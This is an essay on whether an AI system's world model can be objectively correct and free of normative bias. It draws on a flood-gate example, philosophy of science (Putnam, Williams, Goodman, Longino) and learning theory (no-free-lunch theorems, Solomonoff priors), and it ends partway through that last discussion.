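# Can an AI's world model be objectively correct and free of normative bias?

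## World models, correctness and the meanings of "normative bias"

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents the system's environment and predicts how it will change, including in response to the system's own actions. The idea predates AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small-scale model of reality and test actions on it before taking them, as Zhang, Wald and colleagues recount in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026). Engineers now train world models on video, sensor recordings and logs of actions and their outcomes, and use them to plan robots' movements, test driving software and forecast the weather.

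Anyone who relies on an AI's world model wants its predictions to be true, regardless of what its builders or funders would like to hear. Whether that is possible depends on what "correct" and "normative bias" mean. Each term covers several properties that don't always occur together in practice.

### What goes in, what comes out and what stays outside

Suppose a town council keeps a computer model of the river above the town. Every hour, the model takes in a proposed position for a relief gate, which can divert water onto farmland, along with the record so far of water levels at a few gauges, rainfall in the town and past gate positions. It then gives a probability for each possible water level an hour later.

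The general form is the same. Write $o_t$ for the sensor readings at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action taken then, and $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$ for the history. A world model is a learned distribution over what comes next:

$$\hat{p}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Few systems predict directly from the raw history. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, divides prediction into steps. An encoder compresses the history into an internal state, which for the river might track something like how wet the hills are, though no gauge measures that. A dynamics function predicts the next internal state from the current one and the action. A decoder then turns the predicted state into predicted readings. To look further ahead, the system feeds the predicted state back into the dynamics function, and small errors can grow with each repetition.

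The formula has no term for what anyone wants. Chu and colleagues deliberately leave the reward and the planner (the part that chooses actions by comparing predicted outcomes with a goal) out of the world model. They call the world model descriptive and the planner normative. They keep the two separate so that engineers can check whether a failure came from the dynamics or the objective, and so that one model can serve many planners. The householders by the river want dry cellars and the farmers want dry fields, so they will disagree about the gate, but both groups can use the same flood probabilities.

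*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model more broadly, as a system that predicts reward as well as the next state and observation. Predicting reward is still prediction, but somebody had to decide what would count as reward. Some agents also have no separate world model. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines an agent trained to play the survival game Crafter by a method that builds no explicit model. The agent's value function, which estimates total future reward, contained an implicit model of the game, and its estimates relied heavily on the agent's inventory as a sign of progress. Richens, Everitt and Abel, in *General agents need world models*, proved more generally that any agent that can generalize to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer can extract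 from its behaviour. Describing and choosing are therefore distinct roles, but an agent may not have a separate component for describing that somebody could take out and check for bias.

The term "world model" now covers quite different systems. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, it means a compact dynamics model, such as those in Dreamer and MuZero. Video predictors such as OpenAI's Sora generate future frames. Latent predictors, such as the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predict an abstract summary of the next observation rather than its pixels. Language models predict the next word, and researchers dispute how much of a world model they acquire by doing this. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of object that are called world models. It distinguishes a narrow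 definition, which requires that the model can be used to answer questions about actions, from a broad one, which includes anything that predicts or generates future states.

### Four meanings of "correct"

The plainest meaning is accurate next-step prediction: the model gives high probability to what in fact happens next. Most training aims at this directly.

A model is calibrated if events it gives probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. If a river floods on 2% of days, a model that assigns a 2% chance of flooding to every day is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to prepare for a flood. A model can also be accurate but miscalibrated, for example if it predicts the right outcome on 97 days in 100 but assigns 100% probability to every forecast.

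To be correct, an interventional prediction must match what would happen if someone imposed an action, which can differ greatly from what usually follows that action in the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm breaks in the hills on one day in ten. On those days a shepherd phones the gatekeepers before any gauge has moved, and nobody logs the call. The gatekeepers open the relief gate on 90% of storm days and, for maintenance, on 10% of calm days. On storm days, the town has a 60% chance of flooding if the gate is shut and a 30% chance if it is open. It never floods on calm days.

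| Gate | Chance of flood on such days in the log | Chance of flood if the council imposes this position every day |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 15% | 3% |
| Shut | 0.7% | 6% |

Opening the gate halves the risk, but in the log an open gate looks about twenty times as dangerous as a shut one because the keepers open it when trouble is coming. A model trained on that log can be as accurate as the log allows, and perfectly calibrated as long as the keepers behave as before. But a planner that relies on the model will keep the gate shut even when opening it would reduce the risk.

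According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), this cannot happen if the logged action carries no information about the world beyond what the history already contains. The keepers' action carried information about the telephone call, which the history left out. If someone had recorded the call, no special causal method would have been needed. Madapathi (2026) makes the general point in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that an ordinary model can learn the right interventional predictions from enough logged data if it has the full state and nothing unobserved affects both action and outcome.

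Trained models can fail to capture what an action directly affects, and their prediction error may not reveal it. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) built a synthetic world of four objects and three irrelevant variables, with a hidden context that made the irrelevant variables change with the action during training. One of their models routed the action into an irrelevant variable in every test case. The model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where the action entered the system.

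A model may also be correct in its structure, meaning that it has the same states as the environment and the same rules for moving between them. If two different sequences of wet and dry weeks leave the hills in exactly the same condition, a model with the right structure makes the same forecasts after both. A model without that structure may still give answers that usually look as if it had it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a game in which players drop disks into the seven columns of an upright grid until it is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board, but if the grid has 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns take so long to fill.

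Vafa and colleagues also proved that getting the legal next moves exactly right in every reachable state is enough to recover the whole set of legal sequences. The problem therefore arises when a model gets them nearly, but not exactly, right. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, found the same problem in trained networks. They made artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which moving left and then right always returns to the starting state. They held out 5% of the moves from training, all of which could be inferred from the remaining moves and that rule. Networks trained to predict the next state fitted the moves in their training data but did no better than chance on the held-out moves.

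The four meanings would coincide for a perfect model of a fully observed world. Real models fall short of that, so calling one "accurate" means little until someone specifies which kind of accuracy they measured.

The list leaves out two popular tests, whether a model's output looks right and whether the model is useful. On the first, Zhang and colleagues warn that a generated building can look sound without having a stable structure, and that every system trained inside a flawed simulation inherits the flaw. As for usefulness, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to predict its next observation in a text game, then repeated the training with mismatched observations. Prediction accuracy dropped by 29.8%, but the rate of solving tasks at the first attempt dropped by only 2.75%. Models that make different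 predictions can even be interchangeable for a given set of goals, which researchers call value equivalence. Usefulness matters a good deal, and Yu and colleagues rank it highest among their tests for models meant to guide action. But a model is useful only for some purpose, so usefulness is an odd test of objectivity.

### Three kinds of normative bias

Some writers treat freedom from values as part of what a world model is. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of video generation, describes a physical world model as one that explains the world through objective laws, independent of the agent's subjective experience. *The Scientist AI*, a proposal for an AI system without goals of its own, points to the laws of physics, which predict a system's future state and include no preferences about it. This view conflates faithfulness to the facts with the absence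 of normative commitments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* treats under separate headings. A gauge that always reads ten centimetres low makes the river model wrong, and biased in the statistician's sense, even though no one's values caused the error. Conversely, values can shape a model whose forecasts are all sound. They can enter a model in at least three ways, all of which can occur in the river model.

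Distortion by preference occurs when a prediction differs from what the evidence supports because someone wants or approves of a certain outcome or answer. For example, the evidence puts the chance of a flood on festival weekend at 20%, but engineers adjust the model until it gives 5% because the mayor wants visitors to come. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes perception as changing the belief to fit the world and action as changing the world to fit the goal. The engineers' adjustment is neither perception nor action, because it changes the belief to fit the goal. The sociologist Max Weber, who originated the demand for value-freedom in social science, ruled this out. *Social Science, Value Free* summarizes his view as being that the truth of a hypothesis is in no way a matter of anyone's moral, political or aesthetic preferences.

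This is the easiest of the three kinds to define and, given enough data, to detect, because it damages calibration. The weekends marked 5% will flood one time in five. A few weekends may not reveal the error, though. Even at a true risk of 20%, five festival weekends in a row would stay dry about a third of the time, and the mayor could cite them as support for the 5% forecast.

Selection by interest is a choice, guided by someone's purposes, of what to model and how finely. The council puts its gauges beside the rich district. The model then forecasts the water street by street on that bank, and gives one vague figure for the whole poor quarter opposite. Every one of those forecasts may be true and well calibrated, the vague one included. A check against the record would turn up nothing to correct, and the people in the poor quarter would still learn too late which of their streets to leave.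 (If the model carries the rich district's levels across the river and keeps the same narrow margins of error, that is ordinary inaccuracy on top.)

Building a world model seems to require some selection. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources, and compression has to leave something out. Weber thought social science also requires selection, because investigators can only pick their objects out of an infinitely complex reality by relating them to values. He also thought that picking an object this way does not mean judging it good or bad.

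A variable has evaluative content when its meaning includes a value judgment. Suppose the river model outputs yes or no for "acceptable risk" on each street. Gauge data can help establish that a street has a 1% chance of flooding in a given year, but not that this risk is acceptable, or to whom. The council can declare that "acceptable" means anything below 1% a year. The output then becomes an ordinary fact about probabilities, but choosing the threshold still took a value judgment, which a reader who sees only the word "acceptable" may miss.

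A prediction about how other people will evaluate something, such as "The council will call this risk acceptable," can be true or false like any other prediction. Chu and colleagues note that what happens next in the social world depends partly on what people think ought to happen. A good model of a town therefore has to represent the town's norms, but representing them does not commit the model to them.

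### The norms that have to stay

A world model still needs some norms. Calibration is one, and so are the requirements that forecasts fit the record and not contradict each other. These are epistemic norms, or standards for good belief, and a learner without any would have no grounds for preferring a forecast that fits the evidence to one that doesn't. *Values in Science*, part of an open textbook, presents the philosopher Helen Longino's version of the distinction. She calls the internal rules of science, such as accuracy, consistency, simplicity and testability, "constitutive" values, and the personal and social values that scientists bring with them "contextual" values.

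In most cases, we can roughly separate the two by reversing what people want and checking whether the forecast changes. If a drought made the mayor desperate for the river to rise, the adjustment that lowered the flood probability for the festival would now raise it, while the demand for calibration would leave it where the evidence put it. The test is less decisive for simplicity, which can favour one model over another when both fit the record equally well. Philosophers in the feminist tradition to which the textbook assigns Longino also doubt that scientists ever keep contextual values out entirely. Still, the test is enough to define the question of which of distortion by preference, selection by interest and evaluative content designers can remove from a world model while keeping its epistemic norms, and how.

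## Choosing the variables: is there a value-free description of the world?

Before anyone can check the river model against the river, someone has to decide what it will predict. It could predict the water level at each gauge, the number of streets under water, or whether tomorrow will be a flood day. A 70% forecast of a flood day is neither right nor wrong until someone defines "flood day". If one engineer counts every day when water leaves the channel, and another counts only days when it enters a building, their models can give 70% and 20% for the same day and both be well calibrated.

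The variables also limit which situations a model can tell apart. If its only output is "flood day" or "no flood day", one flooded street and a flooded district are the same outcome. People choose variables to suit their purposes, so a model can reflect their interests and contain value judgments before it is trained on any data. Some philosophers conclude that no description of the world is independent of the people who give it, while others think that science could in principle arrive at one.

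### Three objects or seven

*Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics* (Marvan, 2016) reconstructs the philosopher Hilary Putnam's small example of how much depends on vocabulary. In the example, a world contains only three individuals, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Most people would say that it contains three objects. But some logicians hold that any two things have a sum, which is also an object. They would count seven objects: the three individuals, the three pairs and the one triple. For $n$ individuals the count is $2^n - 1$, because each individual is either in a given sum or out of it, and the empty combination doesn't count.

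Putnam thought it made no sense to ask how many objects there really are until someone has fixed a way of counting. He called this conceptual relativity. Nobody can combine the two descriptions, since a world can't contain exactly three objects and exactly seven. But each can be translated into the other. Suppose $x_1$ is red, $x_2$ is black and $x_3$ is white. The logician says that some object is partly red and partly black. Someone who counts three objects will deny that, but can agree with it once it is restated as "there is a red object and a different, black object". The two descriptions explain and predict the same things.

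Peter van Inwagen objected to the example, arguing that a convention can't bring objects into existence. Barry Smith objected that sums such as someone's nose plus the Eiffel Tower play no part in scientific laws. Marvan takes these objections seriously but thinks physics supplies better cases. Physicists can rewrite certain theories about fermions, particles that can't share a quantum state, as theories about bosons, which can share one, and both versions predict the same observations.

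An engineer modelling a river can store the levels at two gauges, say 3.0 and 2.4 metres, or their average and difference, 2.7 and 0.6. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so there is no point arguing about which is the real state of the river. Most choices of variable, however, lose information. If a council reduces a list of flooded streets to a record of whether it was a flood day, it can no longer tell from that record which streets flooded.

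### The view from nowhere

Some descriptions depend on the describer more than others. Whether a river feels cold depends on who puts a hand in it, but its temperature doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel describes three steps to objectivity. First, we recognize that things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. Second, we recognize that the same properties affect other things too, and can exist when nobody perceives them, so they need not resemble the way they appear to us. Finally, we try to form a conception of those properties that doesn't depend on any perspective, which Nagel called the "view from nowhere".

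Bernard Williams used the term "absolute conception" for a description of the world that any investigators could reach, however different from us they were. It would include mass and shape but leave out colour, which he thought depended on our kind of eyes. It would also help explain how views that depend more on a particular standpoint arise, much as a survey of a hillside and the laws of optics explain why a person at the top and a person at the bottom each look tiny to the other. Williams thought that if scientists came to agree on an answer, the best explanation might be that the answer describes how things are. Even if everyone came to agree on an ethical question, he expected the explanation to be something else, such as their history.

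Putnam argued against this idea in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. He doubted that colour and heat belong to the observer rather than to the world. Ordinary words such as "hot" and "green" are vague, and scientists have to make them precise before using them, but the same is true of "one second", and nobody infers that events don't take time. He also noted that "supply" and "demand" can't be defined in the language of physics, so a physicist can't explain how they are related, even though people and goods obey physical laws.

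Putnam's main objection was that the absolute conception can't explain how it describes the world. Physics might predict the marks and noises that people make, but explaining how these come to be a view of the world, right or wrong, requires the notion of describing, which Williams agreed doesn't reduce to physics. Putnam returned to the point in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'philosophy as a humanistic discipline'* (2001). Williams had defined absoluteness by convergence, meaning that investigators come to share beliefs, but sharing a belief is not a physical property either, so the definition relies on something that the absolute conception excludes. Putnam instead accepted many true descriptions in many vocabularies and called none of them "absolute".

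A. W. Moore has defended the possibility of an absolute conception with an argument that starts from Williams's remark that knowledge is "of what is there anyway", rather than from physics. Moore (2003) argues in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* that two people may both know something and yet be unable to combine what they know by adding one claim to the other. But if both claims are about the same world, he argues, there must be a coherent account of how they are related. Jerry Fodor, reviewing Moore's book on the subject in the London Review of Books, wrote that a view from somewhere can therefore still be objective, as long as a wider view can include both it and its rivals.

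Suppose two gatekeepers measure the river at the same bridge, and one reports two metres while the other reports five. A surveyor finds that their gauges start from different zero marks, then works out both readings from one set of heights. Moore's argument makes it reasonable to look for a single account like this whenever two well-supported descriptions seem to clash. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one, and it depends on the premise that all true beliefs are about one world, which someone could reject.

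Putnam seems right that physics alone can't completely describe a world with people in it. A world model needs variables with definite meanings and predictions that stay true when translated into another adequate vocabulary, but it doesn't need a complete description. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, an absolute conception might help people settle disputes and predict events, but they can do both without it.

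### Choosing the question and changing the answer

In every model built so far, people have chosen the variables according to their interests. It doesn't follow that those interests affect whether statements made with the variables are true, though people who discuss the role of values in science often conflate the two claims. The council put its gauges beside the rich district because it cared more about that district, but if the water there stood at 2.4 metres last night, that is true for the farmers as well.

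Putnam's counting example, which people sometimes cite for the second conclusion, supports only the first. Convention decides whether sums count as objects, but once that is settled, the answer is three if they don't and seven if they do, whatever anyone prefers. Marvan stresses that Putnam never stopped believing in a world independent of minds. Nelson Goodman held that different correct descriptions describe literally different worlds, a step Putnam refused to take.

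If the model has no variable for the farm labourers' cottages, a planner using it will ignore the harm of flooding them. Some vocabularies also make it much harder to learn from limited data, as Goodman tried to show with his invented colour word "grue".

All this assumes variables such as water levels, whose meaning contains no judgment about what is good or bad. The two conclusions are harder to keep apart when the variable is "harm" or "poverty", because the interest is, or at least seems to be, part of what the word means.

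### Words that describe and judge

Philosophers call such concepts thick, a term Williams introduced in 1985. Calling an act "cruel" condemns it, as calling it "bad" does, but "bad" tells us little about what happened, while "cruel" fits only some bad acts. Williams described thick concepts as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding", meaning that the facts can show that someone has misapplied one, and that applying one usually gives people a reason to act.

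Philosophers disagree about whether "cruel" can be split into a neutral description and a separate judgment that acts of that kind are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn among those who think it can, and Williams and Putnam among those who think it can't. The best-known argument against splitting comes from John McDowell. If "cruel" had a neutral part that covered exactly the cruel acts, an outsider who shared none of our concerns, and couldn't even imagine sharing them, could learn that part and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought this was impossible, because the outsider might recognize torture as cruel but would be baffled when we called an apparent kindness a subtle form of cruelty. McDowell concluded that no neutral description covers the same acts as the word.

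Those who favour splitting point to thick words that some speakers reject. "Lewd" belongs to a particular sexual morality. Someone who doesn't share that morality can agree that a dance was an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it, which suggests that the description and the condemnation are separate. Hare made this kind of reply to Philippa Foot, who had argued that some facts settle an evaluation whatever anyone's values. On her view, a remark that causes offence by showing a lack of respect is rude. Blackburn thinks that people use words like these to convey an evaluation, but that the evaluation isn't part of what the words mean.

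McDowell's argument is also less decisive than it looks, because he could be right about the outsider even if the description and the evaluation are distinct. Stephan Burton, for example, suggested that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". On that analysis, no neutral description picks out all and only the selfish acts, because whether putting oneself first was bad depends on the details of each case.

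The dispute matters in practice when someone asks a world model, "Will this action cause harm?" Suppose a storm is coming and the model makes two predictions, again with invented numbers. If the council opens the relief gate, water will flood 60 labourers' cottages on the farmland and do €2 million of damage. If the gate stays shut, water will flood ten large houses in town and do €5 million of damage.

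Hare's approach works well here. The model predicts the number of homes flooded and the cost of the damage, and people decide how much each matters. All four figures can be correct and the council can still disagree about which gate position does more harm, because shutting the gate loses more money and opening it floods more homes. If the model returned only "shutting the gate is more harmful", that output would rely on one side's definition of harm without stating it.

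McDowell would say that the list of outcomes will never be complete. A farmer who agreed to the flooding in return for generous compensation may lose a crop without, arguably, being harmed. A labourer whose cottage stays dry may feel wronged on learning that the council was ready to flood it without asking. An engineer can add consent to the list, and then disrespect, but someone who understands why harm matters would recognize the next unusual case before it was listed.

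The model could instead learn the word "harm" from many examples of people's verdicts. Whether it could then handle new cases would need testing. Success would count against McDowell's view only if the model had learned the word without also learning to represent the concerns behind it, which would be hard to establish. Either way, it would be predicting that certain people would call the action harmful. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and Moore extends the distinction to concepts. An anthropologist can see and report that villagers are applying one of their thick concepts correctly without sharing the outlook behind it. A model that predicts verdicts likewise mentions the concept of harm without using it.

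The engineers still have to choose whose verdicts the model predicts, since the labourers and the householders may answer differently. Anyone who asks a predictor about harm must make the same choice, including the designers of the Scientist AI guardrail. If the output is "no harm" when the evidence supports only "most householders in town would not call this harm", the user has received a moral judgment presented as a forecast.

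### When people label facts and when they label violations

It seems safer to have people label only the facts and let a program apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether the rule was broken. They wrote a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each listed three features, any one of which broke the rule. For example, a dog broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

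For each setting, the researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments. In the descriptive condition, twenty people labelled each item without seeing the rule. They said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any feature. Another twenty people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. In all, 3,373 people took part, including those in a third condition described below.

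The descriptive labels produced more violations in every setting, although the two methods should have agreed if judging a violation were just a matter of spotting features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The share of items on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. It was 63% among meals on which the descriptive labellers disagreed with one another. Seeing the rule also made people less likely to say that a feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features.

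When the researchers tested the models against people's direct judgments, those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

One explanation is that "large" means something different when the question is about an apartment. If so, both groups may have correctly answered slightly different questions. To test this, the researchers told a third group what the descriptions were for, such as judging whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space, but didn't show them the rule. Their labels still differed from those of the people who judged violations. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer would condemn someone, which would mean the consequences of error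 affect their judgment. Preference could also distort their judgment, if reluctance to condemn makes a dog look smaller. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no independent standard, such as the dogs' weights.

That also limits what the result shows about thick concepts. "Large" is vague but hardly a moral term, so a gap there doesn't show that fact and evaluation are inseparable. The result does count against assuming that a program can reproduce people's judgments by adding up their descriptions. Its exact numbers are out of date, because the labels date from 2020 to 2022 and the models, a standard image classifier and a small language model, were far weaker than current systems. The researchers found the same excess of violations on a larger, existing collection of comments. But they deliberately chose items on which a feature was arguably present, and recruited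 all their participants through one online labour platform in the United States and Canada, so the gap could well be a different size elsewhere. They call for further tests with other groups, including experts.

### Keeping mixed claims honest

Scientists can't always avoid thick concepts by sticking to measurements. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. One example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Some psychologists define well-being as a favourable balance of emotions, others as satisfaction with one's life, and others as good functioning. Each can be measured, but choosing among them requires a judgment about what it means for a life to go well.

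This differs from selection by interest. Someone may study commuting because they care about commuters and still measure only travel time. It also differs from wishful thinking, since a researcher can adopt a definition of well-being and then honestly report results they had hoped not to find.

Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could keep their claims free of values by distinguishing appraising from estimating. Appraising something means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing meets it, while estimating means judging how far the thing has the features the ideal describes, without needing to endorse it. A researcher following this approach would say, "If well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes are associated with less of it." That is often good practice, and a world model could attach a similar condition to every output about harm. But stating the condition doesn't settle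 which definition to use, and psychologists of well-being want to know, among other things, which emotions are in fact good for us.

Giving "intelligence" a technical definition doesn't make it value-free either. Some researchers have tried to replace it with a statistical quantity called *g*, which captures how far people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) reply that *g* covers only the most general of the abilities these researchers study, and that judgments about which abilities matter still shape the field. They make the same argument about the tests engineers use to compare AI systems, because someone has to decide which tasks are important enough to include.

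Alexandrova therefore wants to keep mixed claims in science and govern them by three rules, which are to identify the value judgments in the methods and measures, check whether the claim depends on the disputed ones, and consult the relevant parties. The second rule can prevent a lot of argument. Suppose half-opening the gate would flood four cottages, do €200,000 of damage and keep the town dry. Then it does the least harm on either measure, and the council can say so without deciding whether to measure harm by money or households. If the only options were fully open and fully shut, the ranking would depend on the measure, and the council would have to ask the people in the cottages as well as those in the large houses.

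Helen Longino also relies on consultation, but for every kind of science. In her view, data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and when a whole community shares an assumption, nobody in it is likely to notice the values it reflects. She concluded that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individual scientists, and comes in degrees. A community is more objective if it provides places for criticism, changes its views in response, holds itself to public standards, and treats qualified critics as intellectual equals whatever their social position. If all the river engineers live on the rich bank, they may never wonder why the far bank gets a single figure until a resident of the poor quarter asks. Still, a community could meet all four conditions and agree on something false, so Longino's standard can't replace checking forecasts against what the river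 does.

In her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*, Donna Haraway defended a form of objectivity but attacked the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere. She thought that objective knowledge is partial and comes from a particular place, and that the people who produce it should say where that is and answer for what they see from there. She also rejected relativism, because if every position is as good as any other, nobody has to answer for the one they take. Nagel's method is meant to remove the observer's position from the description, whereas Haraway wanted the position stated. The council could do both. It could report levels in metres above the sea, which any surveyor can check, and print a map of the gauges beside each forecast, with the names of the people who chose where to put them. The forecasts for the rich bank would be as accurate as before, and people in the poor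 quarter could see that they had no gauge.

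## What data cannot settle: priors and rival models that fit equally well

Suppose everyone in the town agrees on what the river model should predict, and the log of gate positions and water levels contains no errors. Every entry fits the plain rule that opening the relief gate lowers the water at the bridge by 30 centimetres. The entries fit equally well with a year-end rule that opening the gate lowers the water by 30 centimetres until 31 December and raises it by the same amount from then on. The year-end rule is absurd, but nothing in the log counts against it. If a learner selects the plain rule, something other than the data must have determined that choice.

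For a learner that works with probabilities, that reason is its prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees data. Bayes' rule shows how the prior and the data $D$ combine when two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ compete:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If $A$ and $B$ fit the data equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Many learners, including most neural networks, have no explicit prior, but their architecture and training procedure still favour some hypotheses over others. Engineers call this tendency an inductive bias. "Bias" is a technical term here, and whether an inductive bias is ever normative is a separate question.

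### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman made the problem famous with an invented colour word. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. But the first emerald examined after *t* will be green if the first hypothesis is true, and blue if the second is.

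If "grue" is objectionable because its definition mentions a date, the same objection can be made to "green". Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* that are blue and to other things that are green. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that the two languages are exactly symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or logic favours "green".

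Richard Swinburne pointed out that people can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but they can't tell that it is grue. The same is true of a camera, which is a good reason to build models on colours rather than on grue and bleen. But this doesn't rule out a change at *t*, and such changes sometimes happen. If the council replaces the gate's motor on 31 December and an electrician wires it backwards, the command to open the gate will raise the water. A sensible learner therefore gives hypotheses like the year-end rule a low but nonzero probability.

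Goodman answered that people should make predictions with the words they have used most often in past predictions, which he called better "entrenched". This is a fairly good description of what people do. But it makes good prediction depend on the history of a language, and people developed their languages for their own purposes. Anyone hoping for a world model free of human interests would want a better reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

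### A theorem about every learner

In the 1990s, Wolpert and Schaffer proved results that seem to rule out any such reason. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the mornings before. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories and $2^7 = 128$ ways of guessing. Someone who always guesses "tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, half the guesses are wrong.

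The same counts hold for all 128 ways of guessing, including the perverse ones that expect a run of good breakfasts to end. Whatever someone guesses on a given morning, half of the histories still possible go that way and half go the other way. The general theorem for yes-or-no questions is that every learner $A$, trained on a sample $S$, has the same expected error on cases outside the sample:

$$\mathbf{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{U}}\left[L_{\text{unseen}}(A(S))\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

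Here $f$ gives the true answer to every case, and $\mathcal{U}$ is a uniform average over every possible $f$. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Engineers usually test models on data held back from training and keep whichever does best, but if Wolpert was right, they would have as much reason to keep whichever does worst.

The theorem's weak point is its uniform average. If all eight breakfast histories are equally likely, each morning is a fair coin toss, and past breakfasts give no information about the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore argue that the theorem's conclusion that no learner succeeds follows from its assumption that learning is impossible.

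Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show how odd the world would be if all datasets were equally likely. At most 1 in 512 binary strings of a given length can be shortened by ten or more digits, so a string picked uniformly at random almost never has a pattern worth finding. Real datasets, however, compress well. They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even on data they weren't designed for. Networks built for images could learn from tables of figures, such as airline delays, once the researchers had rearranged the tables as pictures. Even language models with random weights preferred simple number sequences. Those models had seen no data, so the preference must have come from how people built them.

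This is a good explanation of why machine learning works, but it doesn't remove the assumptions. The world has been compressible so far, but expecting it to stay that way is itself an induction. Another version of the theorem, which needs no uniform average, states that for every learner there is some task at which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that no method can learn everything from data alone, but that a method can still be justified relative to a stated set of hypotheses if it does as well as possible with that set.

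### The strongest candidate for a neutral prior

A uniform prior turned out to be anything but neutral. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed an alternative that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. The number "one thousand 9s in a row" has a short program. A random thousand-digit number doesn't, because the program has to contain all the digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes a universal computer $U$ output $x$:

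$$K_U(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Solomonoff's prior gives a hypothesis $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K_U(\nu)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves its weight. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), interpret the prior as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence with William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simple ones. They call the result "completely objective".

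The obvious worry is that a program's length depends on the computer. The invariance theorem is meant to deal with this. For any two universal computers $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

The proof is that $U$ can produce $x$ by running $V$'s shortest program for $x$ through an interpreter that makes $U$ behave like $V$. The constant $c$ is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every $x$. If $x$ takes billions of bits to describe, a difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters.

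But it matters a great deal for prior odds, because each bit counts for a factor of two. Here is how three computers might treat Goodman's emeralds, with invented lengths:

| Words built into the computer | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" | Prior odds, green to grue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and blue | 100 bits | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| All four | 100 bits | 100 bits | 1 to 1 |
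| Grue and bleen | 110 bits | 100 bits | 1 to 1,024 |

Going from the top row to the middle one shortens one program by ten bits, which shifts the odds by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Going from the top row to the bottom one shifts them by a factor of more than a million. No emerald examined before *t* can change these odds, because both hypotheses fit it equally well. The first emerald examined after *t* will settle the matter, but until then the odds on its colour depend on the choice of computer. Ten bits is a small difference, since even a one-kilobyte interpreter is 8,000 bits long.

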